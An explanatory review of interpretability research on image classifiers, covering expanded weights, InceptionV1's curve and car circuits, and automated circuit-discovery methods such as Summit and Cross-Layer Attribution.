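The expanded weights exaggerate the effect of strong colours. One strong colour is enough to switch the detector off, and a second has no further effect, which makes the computation an OR. But the expanded weights do show that the centre unit depends on an absence of colour, which the exact attributions mostly hide. In the exact attributions, the colour detectors contribute nothing when the image has no colour, because they are inactive, or when it has a strong colour, because the gate is closed. They appear only for faint colours. Ignoring the gates can therefore be more informative than using the correct ones when a unit responds to something missing.

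In a note, *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), from the same series, argues similarly for removing the nonlinearities. It describes the result as "not a great approximation of the model's behavior" but a reasonable guide to counterfactual influence, meaning how earlier units would have affected later ones if the units in between had fired.

Lakshminarayanan and Singh concluded that the discarded gates store almost everything a ReLU network learns. In experiments on the small image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10, they froze the gates of a trained network. They then trained a second network of the same shape, starting from random weights, that used these gates instead of its own. The second network did as well on new images as an ordinary trained network. It did worse when the gates came from early in training.

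This means that two networks can have the same gates but different weights and perform equally well, so a description of the weights alone may leave out much of what matters. The weights are still relevant, since they determine a network's gates and the second network had to learn its own weights. The experiments also replaced all the gates in a network, whereas an expanded weight in InceptionV1 usually skips only a few layers of gates. The approximation is likely to get worse as more layers are skipped. If curve detector 3b:379, which fires in 11% of cases, is at all typical, most gates are off on most images, and the chance that a path is active falls with every layer it crosses.

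*Visualizing Weights* reports that the expanded weights from unit 268 of mixed3b back to conv2d1 form smooth shapes that resemble diagrams of electron orbitals, and that most expanded weights across several layers look similar. The article leaves open how to interpret these shapes.

### The bottleneck in front of the curve detectors

Expanded weights also let researchers skip InceptionV1's bottleneck layers, as Cammarata and colleagues did in their one-step attributions for 3b:379.

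According to *Branch Specialization* (2021), all 30 curve-related units of mixed3b are in its 5x5 branch, which has only 96 of the layer's 480 units. The article puts the probability of this by chance at less than 1 in $10^{20}$. The unit's number is also consistent with this branch, which has channels 320 to 415 if we count from zero in the order in which Szegedy and colleagues list the branches. They state that all the bottlenecks use a ReLU.

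The unit's preactivation is therefore only approximately a weighted sum of activations in mixed3a. Olah's team mentions the ReLU in the guided tour and explains that they generally think of the two layers as a "low rank factorization of a single weight matrix", meaning one large set of weights stored as the product of two smaller ones.

The error comes from bottleneck channels that are off. Suppose one of them receives 2 from one unit in mixed3a and −6 from another, has no bias, and connects to the curve detector with a weight of 1. Its preactivation is −4, so it outputs zero. But the expanded weights still assign contributions of 2 to the first unit and −6 to the second, which makes the total too low by 4. One can correct this for a particular photograph by leaving out the paths through channels that are off and adding the bottleneck's biases. The contributions then add up exactly, but the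 effective weights differ from one photograph to the next.

The approximation probably doesn't change the conclusion that 3b:379 detects curves, since drawings of only a curve also excite it strongly. It matters more for the exact size of contributions and for longer traces. A path from conv2d2 to 3b:379 can pass through three ReLUs: one in the bottleneck of mixed3a, one in mixed3a's output and one in the bottleneck of mixed3b. Using expanded weights to trace the curve detector back to edges ignores all three.

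### When the influence cancels

Exaggerated weights at least have the right sign. In other cases, expanded weights hide a strong influence completely.

Mixed3a contains fifteen units that respond where fine texture meets a smooth area, such as the feathers on a hummingbird's head against a blurred background. These high-low frequency detectors are excited by fine texture on one side and inhibited by it on the other. Unit 345 of mixed3b uses them to help detect vertical boundaries between objects. The texture can be on either side of a boundary, so detectors for both directions strongly excite the unit.

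Fine texture on the left excites one kind of high-low frequency detector and inhibits the other. Both kinds excite unit 345, so when we trace unit 345 back to conv2d2, the products of the weights along the two paths have opposite signs and cancel. The same happens for texture on the right. *Visualizing Weights* gives the example of unit 89 in conv2d2, which strongly influences these detectors but appears to have almost no connection to unit 345 in the expanded weights.

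A toy case shows the arithmetic. A source has an activation of 3 and connects to unit A with a weight of 2 and to unit B with a weight of −2. Both connect to the target *T* with a weight of 1, and there are no biases. The expanded weight from the source to *T* is

$$2 \times 1 + (-2) \times 1 = 0$$

But A has a preactivation of 6 and fires, while B has a preactivation of −6 and outputs 0. *T* receives 6, all from a source whose expanded weight is zero. With the gates included, the path sum is 2 × 1 × 1 + (−2) × 0 × 1 = 2, which gives the correct contribution of 3 × 2 = 6.

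This circuit becomes a boundary detector if the source stands for texture on the left and a second source, with the opposite weights to A and B, stands for texture on the right. The target then receives twice the absolute difference between the two sides.

| Left | Right | A | B | *T* receives | Left's contribution | Right's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
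| 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 6 | −2 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 | −2 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Texture on the left excites the target in the second row and inhibits it in the third, but its expanded weight is zero in every row. No single number could describe this connection correctly, because its sign depends on what is on the right.

This is unlikely to be rare, because InceptionV1 often combines opposite cases so that a later unit responds to either, starting as early as the second layer. The first layer contains edge detectors called Gabor filters, which mostly come in pairs whose weights are negatives of each other. One responds to light on the left and dark on the right, and the other to the reverse. Units in the second layer, conv2d1, are excited by both filters in a pair, so they detect an edge regardless of which side is dark. Multiplying these weights through to the pixels should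 largely cancel them, and a researcher who looked only at the result might conclude that such a unit hardly responds to edges.

### Putting the context back

*Visualizing Weights* names three ways to handle such cases but leaves the details to a future article. All three restore some information about the gates.

One approach is to find the largest gradient that any input can produce between the two units, called the best case. In the toy example this is 2, with A on and B off. The corresponding worst case is −2. When only one layer of ReLUs lies between source and target, the sum of the positive path products is an upper limit for the best case, and the sum of the negative ones is a lower limit for the worst. The expanded weight is the sum of these two limits, so it is zero when both are 0 but also when, as here, they are 2 and −2. Looking at the two limits separately is enough to reveal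 the hidden connection. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* also treats positive and negative influences separately when it connects distant layers.

The limits can be too wide, because there may be no image that opens exactly the gates needed to reach them. They are also harder to calculate with several layers in between, because a unit in the middle can lie on both positive and negative paths, and its gate is either on or off for all of them.

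Researchers can also take the gradient for a particular example, which is the gated path sum from the beginning of this section. The gradient from the left source is 2 in the second row of the table, −2 in the third, and zero in the last, where both gates are closed. Each value is correct for its image, but as with the black-and-white detector, the gradient omits paths behind closed gates, including those that explain why the gates are closed. Even a correct gradient may not predict the effect of removing the source, because the removal can open or close gates.

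The remaining suggestion is to collect the gradients from many examples and factor them into a few typical patterns. Each image provides one row containing the gradient from every source. In the toy example, images with more texture on the left give the row (2, −2), and images with more on the right give (−2, 2). If both are equally common, averaging the rows gives (0, 0) and repeats the original mistake. A factorisation that describes each image as a non-negative mixture of patterns would recover the two cases separately and show which images belong to each.

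Factoring the gradients rather than the weights matters. *Visualizing Weights* warns that a basic factorisation of a boundary detector's weights puts the detectors for both directions into a single component, because unit 345 and similar units use both sets of detectors in the same way. Only the gates distinguish the two directions, and they do so separately for each image. The resulting patterns therefore depend on the choice of images. A case that never occurs in the sample will be missing from the factors, even if the network has the weights to handle it.

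## The curve detector traced back to edges

Researchers traced the curve detectors one layer at a time, which avoided most of these problems. They worked out what the units in a layer detect, read the weights connecting them to the layer below, and then repeated this for that layer. Except at the bottlenecks, no single step crosses a ReLU, and strong paths can't cancel unnoticed because the intermediate units have their own labels and weights. But someone has to label the units in every layer correctly, and the result describes how the units connect, not which ones fired on a given photograph.

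In *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah (2023) compares a network's weights to a program's code and feature visualizations to its variable names. A reader who doubts that a variable holds what its name suggests can read the code that computes it, then the code for the variables used there, and so on back to the input. Olah calls this "a lot of work". In InceptionV1, researchers did it most thoroughly for the curve detectors.

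### From pixels to short lines

The first layer, conv2d0, takes pixels as input, so its weights can be understood simply by viewing them as small images. Most of its units are either colour-contrast detectors, which respond to one hue on one side and the opposite hue on the other, or Gabor filters, which detect edges. A Gabor filter has a band of positive weights beside a band of negative ones, and filters for different orientations have the same bands at different angles. InceptionV1's filters are messier than those of other networks, probably because the training signal was weak by the time it reached the first layer.

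In conv2d1, each unit takes input from a single position, with one weight for each unit in the layer below. The weights therefore have no spatial pattern to rotate, and only the choice of inputs changes with orientation. A detector for vertical edges has positive weights from near-vertical Gabor filters, regardless of which side of the edge is dark, and negative weights from filters for perpendicular lines. A detector for horizontal edges has these signs reversed. Unlike a single Gabor filter, these units tolerate small shifts in an edge's position.

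The windows in conv2d2 are 3x3, so the arrangement of the inputs matters. About a quarter of the units detect lines, with positive weights from edges that lie end to end. The layer's tiny curve detectors work similarly, but the orientation of the edges changes between positions. They come in two kinds. Concentric-curve units respond most strongly to several nested curves with the same orientation and increasing radii, which may be why the later detectors respond to curves of many sizes. Combed-edge units respond most strongly to a line with several shorter lines sticking out at right angles. They also respond to curves and help build the later curve detectors, which also respond strongly to perpendicular lines.

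*Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) shows a separate path for colour, in which colour-contrast detectors feed into line detectors. A difference in colour between the two sides of a line excites the detector for that line, and a change of colour along the line inhibits it. For a perpendicular line, the excitatory and inhibitory contrasts are reversed. Contrasts of all hues have the same effect, so the line detector responds the same way to a red-green boundary as to a blue-yellow one.

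### From early curves to clean ones

The curve detectors in conv2d2 also respond weakly to curves that face opposite their preferred orientation, a flaw the team calls echoes. A likely reason is that a shallow arch and a shallow bowl are both nearly horizontal around the middle, so a unit with a small window receives much the same edges from both.

Mixed3a contains curve detectors that no longer respond most strongly to nested curves. Line detectors in conv2d2 excite them at positions along the curve where the line is tangent to it. For example, an arch detector has positive weights from horizontal line detectors at the top and slanted line detectors on either side. For a rotated curve, the positions and orientations of the lines both rotate. These curve detectors closely resemble the ones in mixed3b, but they still have echoes.

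The detectors in mixed3b have none. Their main inputs are lines and the early curve detectors of mixed3a. *Zoom In* shows the 5x5 grid of weights between an early curve detector and a later one with the same orientation. The strong positive weights form the shape of the curve, and the weights around them are zero or slightly negative. The grid on the left below is an idealised version for an arch, with invented numbers. The grid on the right connects the early and late detectors for a curve rotated a quarter turn.

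$$\begin{pmatrix}0&2&3&2&0\\2&0&0&0&2\\0&0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix}0&0&0&2&0\\0&0&0&0&2\\0&0&0&0&3\\0&0&0&0&2\\0&0&0&2&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights at every point along the same curve. This arrangement is enough to remove the echoes. Suppose an early detector responds with 10 to its own kind of curve and with 3 to the opposite kind, and that at one point along the curve the weights are 1 and −1:

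| Curve at this point | Early detector, same orientation | Early detector, opposite orientation | Contribution from excitation alone | Contribution with inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 10 | 3 | 10 | 7 |
| Opposite | 3 | 10 | 3 | −7 |

If the later detector received only excitation, its echo would be proportionally as large as the early detector's. Inhibition makes the opposite curve lower the preactivation, and the ReLU sets any negative total to zero.

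Early detectors that are only slightly off the preferred orientation also have positive weights, but these are often stronger towards one end of the curve. This fits the geometry, since a curve changes direction along its length and a slightly rotated piece matches one end better than the other.

The weights are also consistent with the units' behavior. The most negative preactivations of unit 3b:379 come from curves more than 45 degrees away from its preferred orientation, as expected if opposing curves inhibit it. When shown angles instead of curves, the detectors responded most strongly where the whole angle resembled the preferred curve, and more weakly where only one of its two lines ran along the curve's tangent. A single line at the right slant matches only some of the positive weights.

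### One pattern in many orientations

Mixed3b contains ten curve detectors, all for curves with a radius of around 60 pixels but each for a different orientation. The weights of one are roughly a rotated copy of the weights of another. Olah and colleagues call this equivariance. If *a* is an early feature at some position, *b* is a later feature, and *T* rotates the features together with their positions, then

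$$W_{a \to b} = W_{T(a) \to T(b)}$$

The weight depends only on how the two features lie relative to each other. The article on equivariance illustrates this with four curve detectors spaced 90 degrees apart in each of the two layers. Sixteen grids of weights connect them, but a researcher needs to understand only four, one for each possible relation: the same orientation, a quarter turn one way, a quarter turn the other way, and the opposite orientation. With ten evenly spaced orientations in each layer, 100 grids would reduce to ten. In the 2021 podcast interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks* (80,000 Hours), Olah put the total reduction for the curve circuit at a factor of 50.

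InceptionV1's design does not force its weights to have this symmetry. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position, but it has to learn separate weights for each orientation. The ten detectors are therefore something like ten measurements of one circuit, and a pattern that appeared in one grid by chance would be unlikely to reappear, rotated to match, in the others. The repetition is good evidence that the pattern is real, but weaker evidence that the units detect curves, because a family of mislabeled units would show the same symmetry.

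The symmetry is also approximate. Olah and colleagues warn that one unit may have slightly different connections or a small exception, which researchers would miss if they treated it as a copy of the others. They chose the four detectors in their example for their clean weights and even spacing.

### Writing the weights by hand

People who expect to find an algorithm in a set of weights may well find one that isn't there. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) therefore tested their account in *Curve Circuits* by using it to build a second network, which they called an "artificial artificial neural network".

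Olah describes the curve network as a clean-room reimplementation, the programmers' term for rewriting a program from a description of what it does, without copying its code. The team started with a network whose weights were all zero and wrote a small Python program that set the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, building up from edges to curve detectors. One author chose the values without looking at InceptionV1's weights.

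The team then drew curves with a range of radii and orientations, showed them to both networks and compared the responses. A tight curve contains more orientations than a flat one. At the extremes, a circle contains every orientation of curve and a straight line contains none. A natural curve detector therefore responds to a wider range of orientations when curves are tight than when they are nearly straight. Plotted by orientation and curvature, its responses form a triangle. *Curve Circuits* reports that the hand-set detectors approximate the natural ones across a range of orientations and curvatures.

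This test is the strongest evidence for the circuit because it could easily have failed. If the team had misunderstood the role of the lines or the opposing curves, a network built on that mistake would probably have responded to the wrong drawings. The hand-set weights show that the algorithm is sufficient to detect curves.

The hand-built curve detectors don't show that InceptionV1 does nothing else to detect curves. InceptionV1's natural detectors are largely indifferent to colour and texture, while the hand-built ones lack this robustness. Olah and colleagues also acknowledge that they don't understand the role of many smaller weights into the natural detectors. Some of these weights may be what makes the natural detectors robust. If so, the hand-built network reproduces the central part of the circuit but leaves out much of what makes it work on photographs.

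The natural detectors also have faults, since barely perceptible changes in the orientation or radius of a drawn curve can shift their activation by several standard deviations. A match in the overall shape of the responses doesn't show whether the hand-set network is fragile in the same way.

A harder test is to replace the original part with the hand-written one in the full network, where later layers depend on it. Olah told 80,000 Hours that researchers can do this for parts they have understood. He also said that the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood had 50,000 parameters, which is less than 1% of InceptionV1.

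### From curves to cars

The weights also lead forwards from the curve detectors in mixed3b to units that detect circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature, as expected if the mixed3b units really detect curves. A circle detector has positive weights from curve detectors placed around a centre, each curving around it. A related unit, which Olah and colleagues call an evolute detector, responds to curves that face away from the centre. They found these arrangements at several scales. The same pattern of weights combines the small curves of conv2d2 into a small circle in mixed3a and the larger curves of mixed3b into a large circle in mixed4a.

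In mixed4a, labels for objects start to replace labels for shapes. Unit 406 is better described as a "tilted circle" detector than as the upward-facing curve detector it resembles, because the photographs that activate it show the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle. The curve label also makes its responses at two other angles confusing. The team uses this unit as an example of how subjective labelling can be. A researcher who kept the curve label would slightly misread every weight into and out of the unit.

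The car detector, unit 447 of mixed4c, comes two blocks later and responds to windows above wheels. Olah and colleagues connect it to three units in mixed4b (237, 373 and 491). In the 2023 talk, Olah describes the inputs as detectors for windows, wheels and car bodies.

The positions of the parts matter as much as the parts. In a simplified version with two positions, windows have a weight of 1 at the top and 0 at the bottom, and wheels have the reverse. An upright car then contributes 2 and an overturned car contributes 0, although both detectors fire equally strongly in both cases. A list of active parts would not show this difference, but the weights do. Olah argues that no description of the unit is simpler or easier to understand than the weights, once the reader knows what they connect.

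The car circuit shows that the method works for objects as well as lines and shapes. Olah and colleagues argue that weights become more useful in later layers because the alternatives become laborious. It is easy to draw a thousand curves to test a curve detector, but testing a dog-head detector from every angle requires a 3D model of a dog. Reading the weights takes the same effort for both detectors.

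However, the evidence is much thinner for the car circuit than for curves. The circuit covers one step, from parts to a whole, and its explanation depends on the labels "window" and "wheel" being accurate. Tracing it back to the pixels would require explaining those detectors and then the shapes they depend on, with more units and more small weights at each layer. Tracing it forwards is no easier, because the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs.

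### Hand-picked cases and qualitative evidence

The curve and car examples are successes that the researchers selected. They show that the method can explain a unit, but not how often it does. The best indication of that is still the team's estimate that it understood about three neurons in ten, which is a judgement of its own work. Olah doesn't claim complete coverage, and says the weights contain plenty of structure but also "lots of things we don't understand".

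As one practical step against cherry-picking, the team lets readers click on any neuron in its online catalogue of the first five layers and see its weights to the 50 most strongly connected neurons in the layers before and after. Sceptics can look for counterexamples there, but they have to judge for themselves whether a confusing set of weights counts as one.

Researchers may also find what they already expect, and curve detectors are especially open to this worry. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* points out that scientists had already found curve detectors in the visual cortex of animals, and that it is easy to guess how a network might build them from edges. Nobody had predicted high-low frequency detectors, which initially confused the team. Yet their weights turned out to be just as orderly, and rotate with the detector's preferred orientation in the same way. This makes it less likely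 that the team was reading its expectations into the weights, though the team still selected this case because it was clear.

Olah and colleagues trained a model loosely based on InceptionV1, forcing half of its neurons to exist in 16 rotated copies. Before examining it, they predicted that if each family in InceptionV1 consists of one feature in many orientations, similar families would form in the new model. In mixed3b they found counterparts for the curve detectors, for detectors of object boundaries and sharp protrusions, and for detectors of fur that parts in a particular direction. They call this a successful and "pretty non-trivial prediction".

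The prediction could have failed, but the risk was modest. The new model's design guaranteed that its features would come in rotated families, so the team was predicting only which features would appear, and it judged the resemblance itself. By the team's own account, the model's accuracy was also abysmal because nobody had tuned it. The result supports the choice of features more than the account of how the weights combine them.

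Evidence for the features also comes from researchers with no stake in the circuits project. *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* examined single units in an image classifier the way physiologists examine single brain cells. Many of the units were selective for the curvature of an object's boundary, wherever it appeared. Their selectivity approached that of neurons in V4, an intermediate visual area in the primate brain. The study measured what the units respond to but did not examine how the network computes it.

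Vision scientists have also criticised the explanations themselves. *Diverse visual feature selectivity is enabled through inhibitory feature surrounds* disputes what it calls the "composition-by-parts" account, in which line segments make a curve, curves make an eye, and eyes, ears and legs make a rabbit. As its title indicates, it emphasises inhibition from surrounding features instead. The criticism is fair for the one-sentence summaries, which usually list only what excites a unit, but it applies less to the curve circuit as the team traced it. In that circuit, opposing curves inhibit the detector at every point. This inhibition may be what removes the echoes, and a diagram of only the positive weights would omit it.

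The complaint that such research is too qualitative is harder to settle. Olah and colleagues reply that the discovery of cells was also a qualitative result. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Olah adds that summary statistics can hide what matters, as in Anscombe's quartet, four sets of points that have the same mean and standard deviation but look completely different when plotted. These are good reasons to look closely at weights before averaging them, but they don't help decide who is right when two people see different algorithms in the same weights.

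The better reply in *Zoom In* is that claims about circuits are falsifiable. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when its weights are edited, and for a small enough circuit the prediction can be derived mathematically. The hand-built curve network meets this standard better than any picture of weights does. Olah and colleagues accept that this limits the scope of their claims, because little about the whole network's behaviour follows from a precise statement about a few neurons.

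The work was also slow. The team expected to understand the curve family in a week but spent months on it. The largest language models in 2021 had hundreds of billions of parameters, several million times as many as the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood. Olah hoped to make analysis at that scale possible by using recurring patterns such as rotational symmetry, by studying larger structures made up of many circuits, and if necessary by having a thousand people audit networks by hand. He thought other AI systems could possibly do the analysis too, but called this "not my favorite option", partly because he wanted people to understand the networks and partly because the proposals for automating the work seemed immature.

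## Selecting paths automatically in image classifiers

Tracing the curve circuit was slow partly because people had to choose by hand which connections to look at. Each curve detector has thousands of weights, and the neurons that feed into it have inputs of their own. Olah's team usually started with the largest weights and stopped when there were too many left to inspect. *Visualizing Weights* describes a long tail of small weights beyond that point and leaves open how much of the explanation lies there. Small contributions can add up: 500 connections that add 0.05 each contribute 25 in total, more than the 15 from three connections that add 5 each. Factoring the weights leaves fewer components to inspect, but they can be as hard to interpret as polysemantic neurons.

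The car circuit includes only three of the car unit's inputs, those for windows, wheels and car bodies. In *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) asked what justifies choosing those three, and how much of the unit's behaviour would remain without the others. Their method scores every kernel (the small grid of weights between two channels) by multiplying the kernel's output by the gradient of the target unit. It then removes all but the highest-scoring kernels and compares the unit's responses to 2,000 photographs before and after the removal.

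They tried this on 60 units in each of several image classifiers, including AlexNet and a version of Inception. Choosing kernels by gradient preserved the units' responses better than choosing them by the size of their weights. One reason is that a large weight several layers back may affect the target only through small weights.

In AlexNet, 12,864 kernels lead to unit 56 of the third convolutional layer, but 13 of them were enough to produce responses highly correlated with the unit's original ones. These 13 mostly detect a magenta dot right of centre, which is much simpler than the unit's feature visualization suggests. Other units lost their original pattern of responses much sooner as kernels were deleted, so the importance of the many kernels that each contribute little seems to vary widely between units.

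The method can also separate the meanings of a polysemantic neuron. One AlexNet unit responds to terriers' faces and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines. Hamblin and colleagues found one set of kernels that preserved the unit's response to terriers and another that preserved its response to cylinders. The two sets shared most of their first-layer kernels but diverged in later layers. When the team instead randomly split the photographs into two halves that each contained both subjects, the resulting sets of kernels were nearly the same.

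### Summit's graphs of whole classes

Hohman, Park and colleagues (2019), in *SUMMIT*, had already automated the selection for InceptionV1, but for a whole class of images instead of a single unit. Their system, Summit, produces what they call an attribution graph for each of the network's thousand classes, using 1.2 million photographs. The nodes are channels in the nine mixed blocks, and the edges connect channels in neighbouring blocks. Summit builds a graph in five steps:

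1. It runs all the images of a class through the network and records each channel's maximum activation on each image.
2. For each image, it ranks the channels of a layer by their maximum and records the top ones, up to 3% of the layer's total. It then counts how many images recorded each channel.
3. For every pair of connected channels, it convolves the earlier channel's activations with the kernel that leads to the later one. This gives a map of the earlier channel's contribution at every position, and Summit keeps the largest value.
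4. For each later channel, it records the five earlier channels with the largest values, and counts how many images recorded each connection.
5. It combines both sets of counts into one large graph and uses an algorithm called Personalized PageRank to score the channels. In each layer it keeps the highest-scoring channels, up to 7.5% of the layer's total score.

In the notation used for a single step back, the influence of channel *i* on channel *j* in step 3 is

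$$L_{ij} = \max_p \sum_d w_{ij}(d)\, a_i(p+d)$$

A channel's contribution to another channel is its activation times the weight, summed over the window, at the position where the sum is largest. Two channels can therefore both rank among the top five contributors to a third even if they contributed in different parts of the image.

PageRank scores each channel by the share of time a random walker would spend there. The walker moves through the graph at random, preferring edges with high counts, and occasionally jumps to one of the channels that the class activates most often. The algorithm takes about 30 seconds per class, and a workstation with eight GPUs produced the graphs for all the classes in under a day.

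The graph for tench, a yellow-brown fish, contains many detectors for fingers, hands and people. Detectors for fish and scales first appear in mixed4d, and none of them respond to a fish's eyes, face or fins. Hohman and colleagues looked at the training photographs and found that most showed a person holding a tench. For comparison, they chose the lionfish, which people tend not to hold because its spines are venomous. The lionfish graph has no people detectors and consists largely of textures such as stripes and quills.

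This is a useful discovery about the classifier, and a researcher studying one photograph at a time might have taken much longer to make it. The photographs support it, but the team didn't remove the hand detectors to see whether the network would still recognise a tench. The detectors could be active in these images, and connected to later channels, without mattering much to the classification.

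Five channels were strongly active regardless of the class, so they wrongly appeared important in many graphs. One of them, channel 67 of mixed3a, responds to the frame of the image. Hohman and colleagues excluded all five and generated the graphs again. They also had to choose the thresholds of 3%, five connections and 7.5%, although they saw few differences between settings when they used many images.

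### A class is not an input

The numbers on Summit's edges are counts of images, not contributions to a single response. A count of 400 means that a connection was among the five strongest into its target in 400 images, however large its contributions were. Summit records five connections for every channel on every image, even if the channel did not fire.

A class graph may also contain a path that was not important in any single image. Suppose channel A is a leading source of channel B in half of the photographs, and B is a leading source of channel C only in the other half. The graph then contains the path from A to B to C, with high counts on both edges, although the two connections were never important in the same image. Running Summit on a single image avoids this, but every count is then zero or one. Researchers who study language models now use "attribution graph" to mean a graph of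 a single prompt, which is closer to tracing one response than to Summit's summaries.

### Finding a concept from a few examples

Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, took up a similar problem without citing Summit. A researcher supplies a few dozen images of a concept, and their method, Cross-Layer Attribution, returns a fixed number of neurons in each layer. It scores the connection from neuron *m* to neuron *n* in the next layer as

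$$|a_m|\,\frac{\partial \lVert a_n \rVert}{\partial a_m}$$

averaged over the images, where $\lVert a_n \rVert$ measures the total response of *n* over all positions. This is again activation times gradient. The method picks an initial set of neurons, then sweeps back and forth through the layers, each time choosing the neurons with the strongest total connections to those already chosen in the neighbouring layer. It stops when the set no longer changes.

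When run on 100 photographs of cabs, minivans, pickups and sports cars and set to select five neurons per layer, the method found all four neurons of the car circuit that Olah and colleagues had traced by hand, along with other units that respond to cars. The agreement with a known circuit is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the additional units belong in that circuit.

For a stricter test, Rajaram and colleagues built a dataset called CatFish, whose images each combine two subjects on a plain background. A "tabby-pajama" image, for example, contains a tabby cat and a pair of pyjamas. They retrained InceptionV1 to recognise 20 such combinations, traced a circuit for each single subject from 25 images, and cut the connections between the first two layers of that circuit.

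Cutting randomly chosen neurons, or neurons chosen for their large weights, hardly changed the network's accuracy. Cutting the most active neurons reduced it on combinations that included the subject, and cutting the traced circuit reduced it much further. The most active neurons overlapped little with those in the traced circuit, which means that many neurons were strongly active on a subject but had little effect on the answer.

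After the team cut the sports car circuit, the network classified images of a sports car and a loafer as any of the combinations that included a loafer, with about equal probability. Apparently it could no longer detect the car but could still detect the loafer. This is better evidence that the circuit detects sports cars than a fall in accuracy, which damage to almost any important part of a network could cause.

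The failure of large weights in this test applies less to the older work on InceptionV1. Olah's team examined the largest weights leading into a unit it had already identified, whereas a large weight on its own has no particular connection to tabby cats.

### Removing a circuit to stop an attack

Rajaram and colleagues then used the method to repair a fault in CLIP, a model that matches images with written descriptions. Text in a picture can cause CLIP to misclassify it. For example, CLIP may classify an apple with a paper label reading "iPod" as an iPod. They collected photographs of red and green traffic lights and added text naming the wrong colour. CLIP got only 3% of these right, so it was following the text almost every time.

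To find the neurons responsible, the team ran Cross-Layer Attribution on 50 unrelated photographs with the words "red traffic light" or "green traffic light" written over them. Setting the resulting circuit to zero removed 6% of the edges in one layer and raised accuracy on the altered traffic lights to 87%. A model that could neither read the words nor see the lights would have to guess between the two colours and would score about 50%, so the result suggests that CLIP went back to using the colour of the light.

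The test covered only two labels and one kind of attack. The team tried three layers and a range of circuit sizes, so the 87% figure may be too high if they picked the best combination using the same test images. Still, the test shows that an automatically selected circuit can be accurate enough to edit. No one had used Summit's graphs to test this.

Cross-Layer Attribution returns as many neurons per layer as the researcher requests, regardless of how many the concept requires. Rajaram and colleagues call this its main limitation. However, circuits of successive sizes consisted largely of the same neurons, so the choice of size matters less than it otherwise would.

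### Many circuits from one image

A photograph of a scoreboard also contains sky, flags and perhaps a clock, and a single circuit for "scoreboard" would merge them. In *Granular Concept Circuits*, Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025) wanted a separate circuit for each. They cite Rajaram and colleagues but not Summit. Their method starts with the neurons for which the photograph ranks in the top 1% of all images, and traces forwards from each. It connects a source to a target in the next layer only if two scores are high enough.

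The Neuron Sensitivity Score measures an effect. The method sets the source to zero, runs the next layer again and records how far the target's activation falls, counting any rise as zero. It then rescales the falls so that they add up to one. The Semantic Flow Score measures co-activation, using the images that most excite each neuron:

$$S_{SF} = \frac{|\text{top images of source} \,\cap\, \text{top images of target}|}{|\text{top images of source}|}$$

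Kwon and colleagues added this second score because a target can depend strongly on a source that seems unrelated to it. The threshold for sensitivity comes from a statistical method for extreme values, and the threshold for semantic flow is the average over all neurons. Targets that pass become the next sources, and the process repeats until no connection qualifies. The scoreboard photograph yielded 17 circuits, including ones for the sky, the flags and the clock.

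To test the circuits, the team removed all the neurons in them and measured the average logit (the network's raw score for a class) over 100 photographs. For comparison, they removed the same number of neurons at random or from outside the circuits.

| Neurons removed | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | VGG19 | MobileNetV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.17 | 17.46 | 20.94 | 17.34 |
| In the circuits | 6.41 | 6.18 | 12.93 | 12.95 |
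| Random | 15.66 | 13.80 | 19.03 | 15.01 |
| Outside the circuits | 16.12 | 14.58 | 19.93 | 15.88 |

The circuits clearly contain neurons that matter, though the difference is much smaller in MobileNetV3. But the method starts from neurons that are unusually active on the photograph, and setting an inactive neuron to zero changes nothing, so removing the most active neurons, as Rajaram and colleagues did, would have been a harder comparison. In a direct comparison on the last block of ResNet-50, removing or restoring edges in order of importance had a slightly steeper effect with Rajaram's method. Kwon and colleagues argue that their circuits capture more of what the model represents because the circuits aren't limited to one class.

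They also asked 33 people to judge the circuits. The participants rated the circuits 3.65 out of 5 for relevance to the photograph and 4.0 for diversity, and more than 90% found the connections appropriate. These ratings measure how sensible the circuits look, which is what the Semantic Flow Score selects for. The score may also exclude important connections. For example, if the images that most strongly activate a window detector are mostly buildings, the score would reject its connection to a car detector, even if the car detector depends heavily on it. The method is better suited to following one concept through the layers than to explaining how a network builds a new concept from parts.

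A residual network adds each block's input to its output, so a channel's signal passes to the channel with the same number in the next block. An edge between those two channels may largely reflect this copying. For example, one of the published ResNet-50 circuits includes channel 861 in four successive blocks.

### What counts as an edge

These methods can disagree even about a single unit. Return to the car behind a hedge, and suppose the car unit has a bias of −8 and three inputs, with invented numbers:

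| Source | Weight | Activation | Attribution | Fall in car unit's activation if removed | Shared top images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheels | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| Windows | 1 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 10% |
| Car bodies | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 70% |

The car unit's activation is 6 + 4 − 8 = 2. Ranking by weight would select the wheels, even though they are hidden in this photograph. Ranking by attribution, which Summit and Cross-Layer Attribution both use in some form, would select the windows. Ranking by co-activation would select the car bodies. Removing either the windows or the car bodies switches the unit off, so their measured effects are equal. Every measure except weight depends on which images the researcher chose.

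Measured effects are closest to what people usually mean by a cause, but they require running part of the network again for each source. They also depend on what replaces the removed activation. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026), which selects connections in vision transformers, uses activation patching, which replaces the original activations with ones from an altered image. The altered images lack the object but otherwise look natural, to avoid giving the network inputs unlike any photograph.

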